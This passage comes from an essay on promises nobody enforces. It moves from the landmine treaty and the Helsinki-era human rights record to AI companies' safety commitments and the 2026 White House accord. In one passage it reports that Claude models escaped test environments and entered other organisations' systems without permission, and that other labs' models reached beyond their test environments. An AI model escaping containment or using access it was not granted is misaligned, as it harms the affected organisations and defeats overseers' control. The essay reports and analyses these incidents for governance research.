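Under the treaty, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use the mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful, and Canada and the United Nations also say that the treaty does not allow it. But Ukraine has about as sympathetic an excuse as a government could have, because it is defending itself against an invader that uses the same weapon on a large scale. Canada continued to give Ukraine military aid despite its legal objection.

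The suspension may damage the norm more than the five withdrawals. Estonia and Finland no longer claim to be bound, whereas Ukraine claims to be a member in good standing whose obligations lapse in wartime, which is when armies use mines. Any other member that goes to war could make the same claim. So far, the harm to civilians has come mainly from other causes. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, but the first withdrawals took effect only in the last week of that year. Russia and Myanmar, which used mines extensively, had never joined the treaty.

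## Human rights declarations: promises without enforcement

Human rights declarations are a hard test of promises that nobody can enforce. A government can invite observers to watch it destroy its landmines, but torture happens in prisons that outsiders rarely see. Because the victims are mostly the government's own citizens, other governments lose little by ignoring the abuse. Researchers have also measured compliance with these declarations more thoroughly than with any weapons ban. Amnesty International and the American State Department have reported on countries' abuses since the 1970s, and political scientists have turned those reports into yearly scores.

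### Two texts without legal force

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Six communist countries abstained, along with South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Its thirty articles include freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, and the right to leave one's country. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting, told the Assembly that the text was not a treaty and created no legal obligation. The UN's Human Rights Commission had decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints, and it held that position for about twenty years. From 1965, governments put much of the Declaration into binding treaties. These treaties set up committees to examine governments' reports, but no body to punish violators.

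The leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most of Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975 as part of a bargain between East and West. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and the signatories agreed not to change them by force. They also promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, to act in line with the Universal Declaration, and to make it easier for divided families to reunite. The diplomats kept the text non-binding by including a clause that ruled out registering it as a treaty. According to the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, the human rights promises alarmed some of Brezhnev's colleagues, but foreign minister Andrei Gromyko assured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

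The signatories had also agreed to publish the Final Act at home and to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how well they were keeping it. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, so Soviet citizens could read what their government had promised.

### Asking Moscow and Prague for reasons

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected accounts of religious persecution, refused exit visas and dissidents locked up in psychiatric hospitals, matched them to clauses of the Final Act, and sent the results to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that campaigners in a minority at home often use international norms to strengthen their position. Because the Soviet government had already endorsed freedom of conscience, Orlov's group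 did not have to argue for it and could simply ask why the government was imprisoning Baptists.

About 240 people in Czechoslovakia signed Charter 77, which appeared in January 1977. The Charter cited Helsinki and two UN covenants that the government had ratified and recently published in its register of laws. It listed the rights that were not respected in practice and proposed a dialogue with the government. The government responded by sacking and interrogating signatories. It also had hundreds of actors and singers endorse a public counter-declaration, although it had never let newspapers print the Charter.

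Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that such groups helped to end communist rule. They gave Western journalists and politicians evidence that was hard to ignore, and in 1976 the American Congress set up a commission to monitor the Final Act. Many Western diplomats had thought the human rights clauses unimportant, but diplomats were soon raising individual cases at the follow-up meetings. By the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev wanted trade and arms agreements with the West, and his country's human rights record was an obstacle to both. The Soviet government began releasing large numbers of political prisoners in 1987. By then, opposition leaders in Prague and Warsaw had spent a decade learning to organise. In November 1989 the Czechoslovak government had to negotiate with Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen.

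For the first ten years, though, the Soviet government's conduct barely improved and in some ways got worse. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The Moscow group disbanded in 1982, when only three of its members still in the country were free. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union reached about 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984. The promise had not changed between those years, but relations with the United States had collapsed.

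The events after 1985 also have other good explanations. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the price of oil fell sharply in 1986, and Poland was deep in debt to Western creditors. Above all, Gorbachev would not send troops to rescue allied governments, which his predecessors had done in 1956 and 1968. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that outside Poland the organised opposition was tiny and that the communist establishments brought themselves down. By 1989, fewer than 2,000 of Czechoslovakia's more than 15 million people had signed Charter 77. Albania, the only communist state in Europe that had refused to sign the Final Act, also abandoned one-party rule in 1990, though it may have been following its neighbours.

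So Helsinki does not meet the test for changed conduct set out earlier, since Gorbachev's refusal to use force might have been enough on its own. It probably did affect which prisoners got out and who was ready to negotiate when the governments weakened. The Soviet Union had already ratified the binding covenant on civil and political rights in 1973, but that produced nothing like Orlov's network. The Final Act had less legal force, but it was published in newspapers, led to regular meetings and came with other things that Moscow wanted from the same governments.

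### The spiral model

*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, draws on histories like this one from eleven countries, including Chile and Indonesia. It combines them into a general account, the "spiral model", which has five phases.

It starts with repression, when the government's opponents are too weak to resist and outsiders hear little. If activists manage to get information abroad, foreign campaigners and governments begin to complain, and the government moves into denial. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink mean something more than denying the facts. The government rejects the idea that outsiders may judge it at all, and calls their criticism interference in its internal affairs. (Syria's denials of gas attacks were different, because they accepted the rule.)

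A government moves from denial to tactical concessions when foreign pressure threatens something it values, such as aid or its standing with allies. It releases a few prisoners or lets a delegation visit, and expects to stop there. But by making the concession it has half-admitted that its critics are entitled to an answer, and groups at home get room to organise. In 1993 President Suharto of Indonesia set up a national human rights commission, which many people expected to be tame. Two years later it reported that soldiers had unlawfully killed six civilians in East Timor. Rhetorical entrapment has its main effect in this third phase, which is also the most precarious because a frightened government can still go back to repression.

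In the fourth phase, prescriptive status, the government ratifies treaties, writes the norms into its own law and stops disputing their validity. In the fifth, rule-consistent behaviour, officials obey the norms in practice.

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same three editors, concedes that their model underestimated the distance between its last two phases. Many governments had accepted human rights in law and gone no further. The book gives several reasons. Autocrats have fewer domestic critics to fear, and some governments do not control all of their own territory. Compliance is also harder when it depends on many people. A legislature can abolish the death penalty with one vote, but ending torture requires thousands of police officers to behave differently when nobody is watching. Finally, a rich or powerful country can ignore criticism that would worry a poor one.

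Many of the original cases came from the 1980s and 1990s, when dozens of countries were becoming democracies for many reasons. Anyone building a model from those cases could easily credit activists with some of that wider change.

### Empty promises

Statistical studies include countries with disappointing results as well as the successes. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government every year on a five-level scale of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six main UN human rights treaties it had ratified. They tested whether ratification predicted the score, after controlling for past repression, wealth, trade, population and democracy.

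Governments that had ratified more treaties were, if anything, more repressive. The relationship was statistically clear for five of the six treaties, all but the one on racial discrimination. In a version of the model that included civil war, ratifying all six treaties was associated with a shift towards repression about two-fifths as large as the shift associated with a civil war. Iraq had ratified five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty was describing its repression as systematic.

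Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification may shield a government by earning it respect abroad for a commitment that nobody will enforce. They admit that they cannot distinguish this from a treaty simply failing to stop a government that was already getting worse. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer report in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that governments with terrible records sign and ratify treaties at about the same rate as those with good ones.

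The 2005 study's more hopeful finding is that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had less repression, whether or not they had ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui conclude that "empty" promises help activists, who use them to press governments, and they credit Thomas's work on Helsinki with a similar argument. Their figures support this conclusion only loosely, because they counted memberships in organisations of every kind and estimated the effects of treaties and memberships separately. The results therefore do not show whether activists achieve more in countries that have ratified.

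In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons examined treaties one by one and tried to correct statistically for the fact that governments choose whether to ratify. In stable democracies, the treaties made little difference to problems such as torture and unfair trials, because citizens already had most of the protections. They also did little in stable dictatorships, where people had strong reasons to use a treaty but could not do so safely. Ratification helped mainly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, because people there still had abuses to complain about and could organise and go to court with some chance of winning.

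### What governments do after public criticism

Unlike ratification, which happens once, public criticism can go on for years. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) studies what followed such criticism in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. It counts how many of three sources shamed a country in a given year: Amnesty, the Western news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN's Human Rights Commission. It then looks at political terror (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment) and political rights (such as competitive elections) in the following year.

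Terror did not fall after criticism. For each additional source of shaming, torture rose by about 0.05 on a three-level scale, a small but statistically significant increase, and disappearances rose by somewhat less. Political rights tended to improve, but the improvement was statistically significant in only some tests.

Violence may rise after criticism because a government is cynical or because it is weak, and Nigeria in the 1990s illustrates both. General Sani Abacha, under heavy criticism after hanging the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa in 1995, held local elections but terrorised voters to keep them away from the polls. He could show the elections to foreigners while making sure they changed nothing. After Abacha died in 1998, the elected government of Olusegun Obasanjo did want reform. It could pass laws and dismiss officers, but could not stop ethnic fighting that killed almost 1,000 people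 within months. A cynical government gives its critics a visible reform and makes up for it with abuse that is harder to trace, which is a serious problem for any norm that relies on outsiders noticing violations.

Critics pick out countries where things are going badly, so some of these countries would have got worse anyway. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this, but warned that the correction was weak for terror. She also accepted that governments might have been even more brutal if nobody had criticised them.

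### Monitors who look harder

These scores all come from reports by people whose standards may have changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Amnesty first focused on political prisoners and did not document the disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although they began in the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture acts it had previously called inhuman treatment.

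To see how this could mislead, suppose a country's police torture 100 people in 1985 and 60 in 2005, and that monitors hear about 30 per cent of cases in the first year and 60 per cent in the second. They would record 30 victims in 1985 and 36 in 2005, a rise of 20 per cent, even though torture had fallen by 40 per cent. If the country had ratified the Convention against Torture between those years, the treaty would appear to have made things worse.

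To correct for this, Fariss needed a measure whose standard had not changed, so he used five datasets on mass killing and political executions, whose compilers revise old entries when new evidence appears. His statistical model combined them with eight scores, mostly from the yearly reports, and allowed the level of abuse needed for each score to change over time. On the corrected measure, the world's governments became more repressive until the late 1970s and have improved since. When Fariss used it to re-examine the Convention against Torture, the link between ratification and abuse reversed, and ratifiers now had slightly better records. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, extended the positive result to UN human rights treaties more generally.

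The 2005 study contained a hint of this. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the apparent harm from ratification halved and was no longer statistically significant. Monitors judging all countries more strictly over time would produce this pattern, because ratifications were rising over the same period. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also compared State Department reports from before and after ratification in a small sample of countries and found no extra scrutiny. But that comparison could detect only scrutiny prompted by ratification itself, not a slow change in what monitors everywhere regarded as abuse.

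Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, looked for the source of the drift. They gave scorers a mix of new reports and reports from 2005, with the dates removed. The scores for the old reports matched those given ten years earlier, so the scorers had not become stricter. A separate machine-learning analysis suggested that the reports themselves had changed, mostly in their content on torture and political imprisonment, and hardly at all in their content on killings and disappearances.

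Fariss's claim that human rights have improved is less certain than the claim that monitors have become stricter. The model's yardstick is data on the most extreme violence, so if governments had committed fewer mass killings but tortured as many people as ever, the model could wrongly attribute the steady reports of torture to stricter monitoring. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov raised this objection in 2018. When they replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, the model produced the same improving trend. The improvement disappeared when they gave every kind of abuse similar weight.

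Even so, the objection takes away much of the evidence that ratifying a treaty makes a government worse. It does not establish that ratifying makes one better. In the 2014 analysis the positive link was weak enough that chance alone would produce one like it about one time in ten, and Fariss notes that better-behaved governments may simply be likelier to ratify. *Sticks and Stones* is less exposed to the problem because it allows for differences between years throughout, although that cannot remove any extra scrutiny that falls only on the countries being criticised. (Anyone who rates AI companies over several years will have the same difficulty if expectations rise.)

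### Treaties are not declarations

The results on ratification concern binding treaties and apply only partly to declarations. Judges can apply a ratified treaty, which was important to Simmons's findings, but a declaration gives them a much weaker basis for a ruling. Researchers also cannot compare signatories with non-signatories for the Universal Declaration, because the Assembly adopted it as a standard for all countries at once.

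The nearest thing to a test is the UN's Universal Periodic Review, which requires governments to do little more than give reasons for their conduct. Since 2008, every UN member has had to appear before the others every few years and answer questions about its human rights record for three and a half hours. The Universal Declaration is one of the standards applied, whatever treaties the country has ratified. Other governments make about 150 recommendations per review, none of them enforceable.

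The UN drew lots to decide the order in which it would review countries' human rights records. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, treats the lottery as a natural experiment, since a random order removes the usual worry that critics pick the worst offenders. Review led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents, put more of their own officials on trial for past abuses, and set up fewer truth commissions, which might have uncovered evidence they wanted to keep hidden. Governments' overall respect for human rights did not change.

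This is better evidence than any of the earlier comparisons, and it fits the pattern in Nigeria. Having to answer to other governments did change how these governments acted, which mattered a good deal to the prisoners they released. But they chose the changes that would look good at the next review and avoided the one that might embarrass them.

### When the critic is a rival

In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. The proposal turned a question about one prisoner into a contest between two countries. Some people in China suggested changing the American embassy's address in Beijing to "Snowden Street", after the man who had leaked American surveillance secrets, according to an essay in Public Seminar.

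Rochelle Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) explains why this is common. When a rival criticises a government, the government's leaders can tell citizens that a hostile power is attacking the nation. Citizens who might have agreed with the criticism then feel some pressure to side with their own country, and defiance becomes popular. An ally's criticism is harder to dismiss this way, and the government has a relationship to lose. But the ally also has something to lose, so it usually keeps quiet. Shaming is therefore "most common in situations where it is least likely to be helpful", according to an excerpt published by UChicago News.

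Data from the periodic reviews support part of this. In 2018 Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments criticize their friends less harshly, but that governments under review accept a friend's recommendation more often than a very similar one from a country with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, so this finding doesn't show that governments follow through.

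Snyder (2019) goes further, arguing that social science gives "at best tenuous support" to a strategy built on shaming. His explanation is that people who feel outsiders look down on their group become angry rather than ashamed, and politicians can build a lasting following on that anger.

It is less clear how often a real backlash happens. Schmidt looked for one across many measures and found none, although some individual cases look like backlash, such as Equatorial Guinea's arrests of gay and transgender activists around the time of its 2019 review. The review may provoke less backlash because every country gets its turn, so no leader can plausibly claim to have been singled out, whereas a senator's street sign is aimed at one government. If so, a standing duty to explain has another advantage over a campaign aimed at one target at a time.

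### Who can use a promise

Despite their disagreements, most of these researchers find that an unenforced promise depends on people inside the country who can use it. *Shaming and blaming*, an article by OpenGlobalRights, draws on data about more than 400 activities by human rights organisations. It concludes that their criticism can change what governments do if they have the right partners, mainly organisations inside the country and other outsiders who add to the pressure. Orlov's group had supporters abroad but little protection at home, and it lasted six years. The equivalent people at an AI developer are its staff, who know when a training run has started and may lose their jobs for saying so.

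Courts help for a similar reason, since they let a citizen demand an answer without first winning over the public. Yonatan Lupu's research, which Schmidt reviews, suggests that human rights treaties work better where other institutions can block the executive. Yet Schmidt finds that governments facing fewer limits from their courts responded more to periodic review. The two results are compatible if review prompts short-term concessions rather than lasting restraint. A leader who answers to nobody can free a prisoner the week before a review and arrest another afterwards, while an independent court makes it harder to do either at will.

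The government must also care what its critics think. Campaigners have the least control over this condition, because it depends on who the critics are and what else they can offer the government. Brezhnev and Gorbachev faced similar complaints about similar promises, but by 1987 the Soviet leadership needed the people who were complaining.

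## What AI commitments require their signatories to justify

Since 2023, AI companies have made several joint promises about safety, and scientists and campaigners have published their own demands. These texts differ widely in who must justify which acts, to whom, by what standard, and whether before or after acting. The companies' most recent promises are not their strictest.

### Reports in 2023, thresholds in 2024

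Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies joined that September. They promised that, before release, their own staff and outside experts would test new models for dangers, including helping people with hacking or biological weapons. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations and safety test results.

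The companies therefore had to report publicly on each release, but they could do so after deciding to release the model. They also set no level of danger at which they would withhold a model, so a company could publish an alarming report, release the model the same day and still meet its commitments.

Sixteen companies went further in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and the company would explain how it had chosen those thresholds. Each company also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

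On paper, this extended the burden of justification from releasing a model to developing one. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own protections are adequate. It can also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In that case, it is supposed to share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

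### How a threshold becomes a demand for evidence

Suppose a framework has a threshold for models that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model, for example by comparing how well novices plan the work with and without its help. If the model makes almost no difference, the developer records the result and carries on. If it makes a large difference, the developer needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

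Frameworks can differ in what they require when it is unclear whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, required stronger safeguards unless staff could make a compelling case that the model was well short of the threshold, so uncertainty counted against the developer. A framework that required safeguards only after tests had demonstrated the dangerous ability would let the developer go without them in uncertain cases, which would give the developer a reason to test less thoroughly.

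A developer that relies on safeguards has to argue that they work. Engineers call a structured argument like this a safety case, and they have long had to write them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. "Safety Cases" (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, divides the possible arguments for AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other measures would prevent one, that the model would not cause one even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability is usually the easiest to show, but developers can no longer make that argument as their models improve. A developer that keeps the same threshold and trains a stronger model each year therefore has to produce steadily better evidence.

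An executive of the company that wants to release the model usually decides whether the evidence is good enough. Outsiders mostly see a summary, at or after release.

### Red lines and a conditional ban

More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and several employees of frontier developers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce that agreement. They left the choice of red lines to governments but offered examples, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons. Developers could not justify crossing such a line once it was set, because governments would accept no reason for doing so. The call therefore puts the burden of justification on governments, which would have to explain any failure to reach an agreement by the deadline.

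The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes much closer to placing a burden of justification on developers. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

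Under these conditions, the default is that nobody builds superintelligence. Anyone who wants to build it has to persuade scientists and the public first, so a company cannot decide for itself that it has met the conditions. The statement does not specify how broad the scientific consensus would have to be or who would measure public support.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document of which one page was signatures. The six leaders were Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. Some reports use the heading "Joint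 Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" for the accord instead.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, recounts reports that the idea for the text came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed it.

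The companies promised four layers of checks, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as their developers want, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
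2. An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

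Most of the explaining under this accord happens inside the company. Staff and auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The auditor checks only whether controls work "as intended" by the company, so a company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. The accord contains no capability thresholds, and a bad finding obliges the company to fix the problem but not to stop training in the meantime.

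Trump called the non-binding accord "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories accepted that turning the accord's steps into law might make sense over time. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the steps, and that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse.

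Commentators disagreed about whether self-policing was an achievement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

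The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

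These dates make it easier for outsiders to recognise a departure, which is the argument's first premise. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, whereas before December a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan describes the promises as still voluntary, which seems more accurate.

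### The Dumfries House Principles

A day later, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten principles on AI. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and Ditchley then developed the principles in confidential talks with participants (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

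Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. The most relevant are that "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and that power "should not be unaccountable". Neither specifies who has to be prudent, or what a developer would have to show anyone before training a model, so they are principles in Finnemore's sense, not norms. One of the more definite "practical implications" beneath the headings is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in a very serious decision about them, such as one about their health or a court case. That would give someone a reason to demand an explanation, but only after the decision, and it has little to do with training dangerous models.

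It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, refers to signatories that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only people from these and other companies who contributed to the text, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines developed with the companies. The difference matters because a company can disown a document it advised on more easily than one its chief executive signed.

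Thesis9 argues that journalists and regulators could still quote the principles against a company that, for example, removed any way to appeal to a human. They could also quote what company representatives said at the launch. George Osborne, who manages OpenAI's work with governments, said developers must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", and a reporter could quote this whenever OpenAI hurries a release. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as if the decisions were theirs alone.

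### The texts compared

| Text | Who owes reasons | For what | To whom | When | By what standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies | Releasing a significant new model | The public | At release | None, beyond reporting the results |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | Developing or deploying a model | The public and home governments, with exceptions | Before and after | Risks below thresholds the company chose |
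| Red lines call, 2025 | Governments | Failing to agree on prohibitions | The public | After the end of 2026 | An international agreement with enforcement |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Anyone who wants to build it | Building superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Before | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| White House accord, 2026 | Staff and auditors | The state of the company's controls | A committee of its board | During training and use | Controls work as the company intended |
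| Dumfries principles, 2026 | Nobody in particular | Choices about AI in general | Not specified | Not specified | General values, such as prudence |

The Statement on Superintelligence is the only one of these texts that requires builders to satisfy outsiders, in advance, by a standard the builders don't control. It gives companies the least freedom to choose whom they have to convince, and it is also the text they did the least to write. The 2026 accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments in requiring a standing external auditor, but weaker in almost every other respect. It did not cancel them, so a company that signed both still has to do what it promised in Seoul.

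### Campaigners inside and outside the industry

The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, was an early advocate of a duty to justify AI development. Its open letter of March 2023 is best known for requesting a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and no leading developer announced one. The signatories, who included Musk, also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. They added that this confidence "must be well justified" and should grow with the size of a system's potential effects. The letter thus set out the burden of justification in general form two and a half years before the Statement on Superintelligence.

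By 2026 the heads of several frontier developers were campaigning too, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) collects their proposals. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American-led standards body to test frontier models, similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Amodei called for slower development at the frontier, and wanted companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. In September Musk proposed that rivals, including three or four leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release.

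These norm entrepreneurs are unusual because they run the companies whose conduct they want to restrain. Henry Dunant, by comparison, had no army. Finnemore and Sikkink explain most such campaigning by empathy or commitment to an idea, and that may be part of it here, since Amodei and Hassabis had both warned publicly about extreme risks from AI years earlier. But a general slowdown would also suit a company that is already ahead. And a leader who says that everyone should slow down together can continue at full speed because the others have not agreed, which is a more respectable form of the familiar excuse about rivals.

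Two weeks after Rubio-Licht's article appeared, Amodei and Musk signed an accord with four commitments, none of which addresses the pace of AI development. Amodei told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The accord includes outside evaluators, which all three men had wanted in some form. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that these evaluators cannot change what companies do without other tools, including a duty for companies to correct the problems evaluators find and ways to tell outsiders about a failed test. The accord includes that duty but makes the company's own board responsible for it.

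Even if the motives were mixed, the public statements are useful because an employee or a senator can now quote Amodei on the need to slow down, much as supporters of European enlargement quoted earlier leaders. This would not have been possible if only academics and charities had called for restraint.

### A cascade, or the same promise again

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm cascade brings in new adopters who fear being left out. The 2026 accord looks more like repetition, because all six companies behind it had already signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia was one of four companies that joined those late. Microsoft and Amazon had signed commitments in both 2023 and 2024 but did not join the 2026 accord. Two months after the accord, people from both companies contributed to the Dumfries principles, which require much less of the companies.

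Safety frameworks are better evidence of a cascade. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by the end of 2025. Some newcomers, such as Amazon and Meta, had shown little public interest in capability thresholds before. They were probably responding to their promise in Seoul and to one another, as the cascade model predicts. The count doesn't show how closely companies follow their frameworks.

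Repeating commitments can still help. The Chayeses thought that governments keep their treaties partly because officials keep meeting and asking about progress, and the December deadlines came out of such a meeting. Each signature also removes an excuse, since a company that has promised external audits cannot later object to them in principle. But a new, easier promise may draw attention away from an older, harder one. Reporters who spend January asking about auditors may forget to ask about the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control.

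AI norms seem to be at two stages of the life cycle. The norm that frontier developers should test for dangerous abilities and publish a safety framework has probably reached an early cascade, at least among large Western companies. The norm that they must justify a dangerous training run to outsiders before it starts is still emerging. A frontier developer would now face awkward questions for having no safety framework, but usually not for starting a larger training run.

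### Moral stigma or a duty to show safety first

Some campaigners would rather not discuss thresholds and evidence. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in "A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development" (2023) that moral stigma could work faster than regulation because it would not have to wait for a legislature or an international agreement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If the public came to see building AGI as shameful, talented graduates would choose other careers, and investors and suppliers would start to withdraw.

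In the earlier inequality, stigma pushes *q*, the chance that the audience accepts an excuse, towards zero. It has the advantage that the public can disapprove of someone without understanding a safety case, and companies can't rewrite it the way they can rewrite a framework. It also affects people that formal promises miss, such as an engineer deciding whether to take a job. The stigma against chemical weapons became so strong that even governments that used gas stopped defending it as an acceptable weapon.

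But people had seen what gas does, and soldiers had other weapons. Many people find AI useful, and it is hard to stigmatise advanced AI without a clear boundary between it and the models they already use. Stigma may also first drive away the engineers who care most about public disapproval, leaving those less inclined to object to a reckless training run. Stigma could also provoke the kind of angry backlash that Snyder expects from shaming over human rights. Because the industry sees itself in a race with China, a politician could easily present the critics as helping a rival.

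A conditional duty to show safety first is easier for developers to accept because it does not require them to see themselves as villains. It also gives a company's safety staff something specific to insist on. Its weakness is that the company usually produces the evidence. Morse and Pratt's experiments suggest that audiences are rather receptive to excuses, so a thick report with a reassuring summary might satisfy most people regardless of what the tests found.

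Stigma and a conditional duty to justify risky development can support each other. After campaigners made landmines look abhorrent, defence ministries found it much harder to ignore requests for reasons. The two strategies can also conflict, because a company that expects condemnation whatever it publishes has less reason to publish its test results. For the next few years the conditional duty seems more promising, mainly because companies have already accepted parts of it in writing. Stigma needs a public that is already appalled, so a serious accident could quickly change that.

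### Whether anyone could meet the burden

Critics of the conditional duty object that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. They argue that demanding proof therefore amounts to a ban, and that its supporters should admit this. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, agrees that such proof is impossible and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence.

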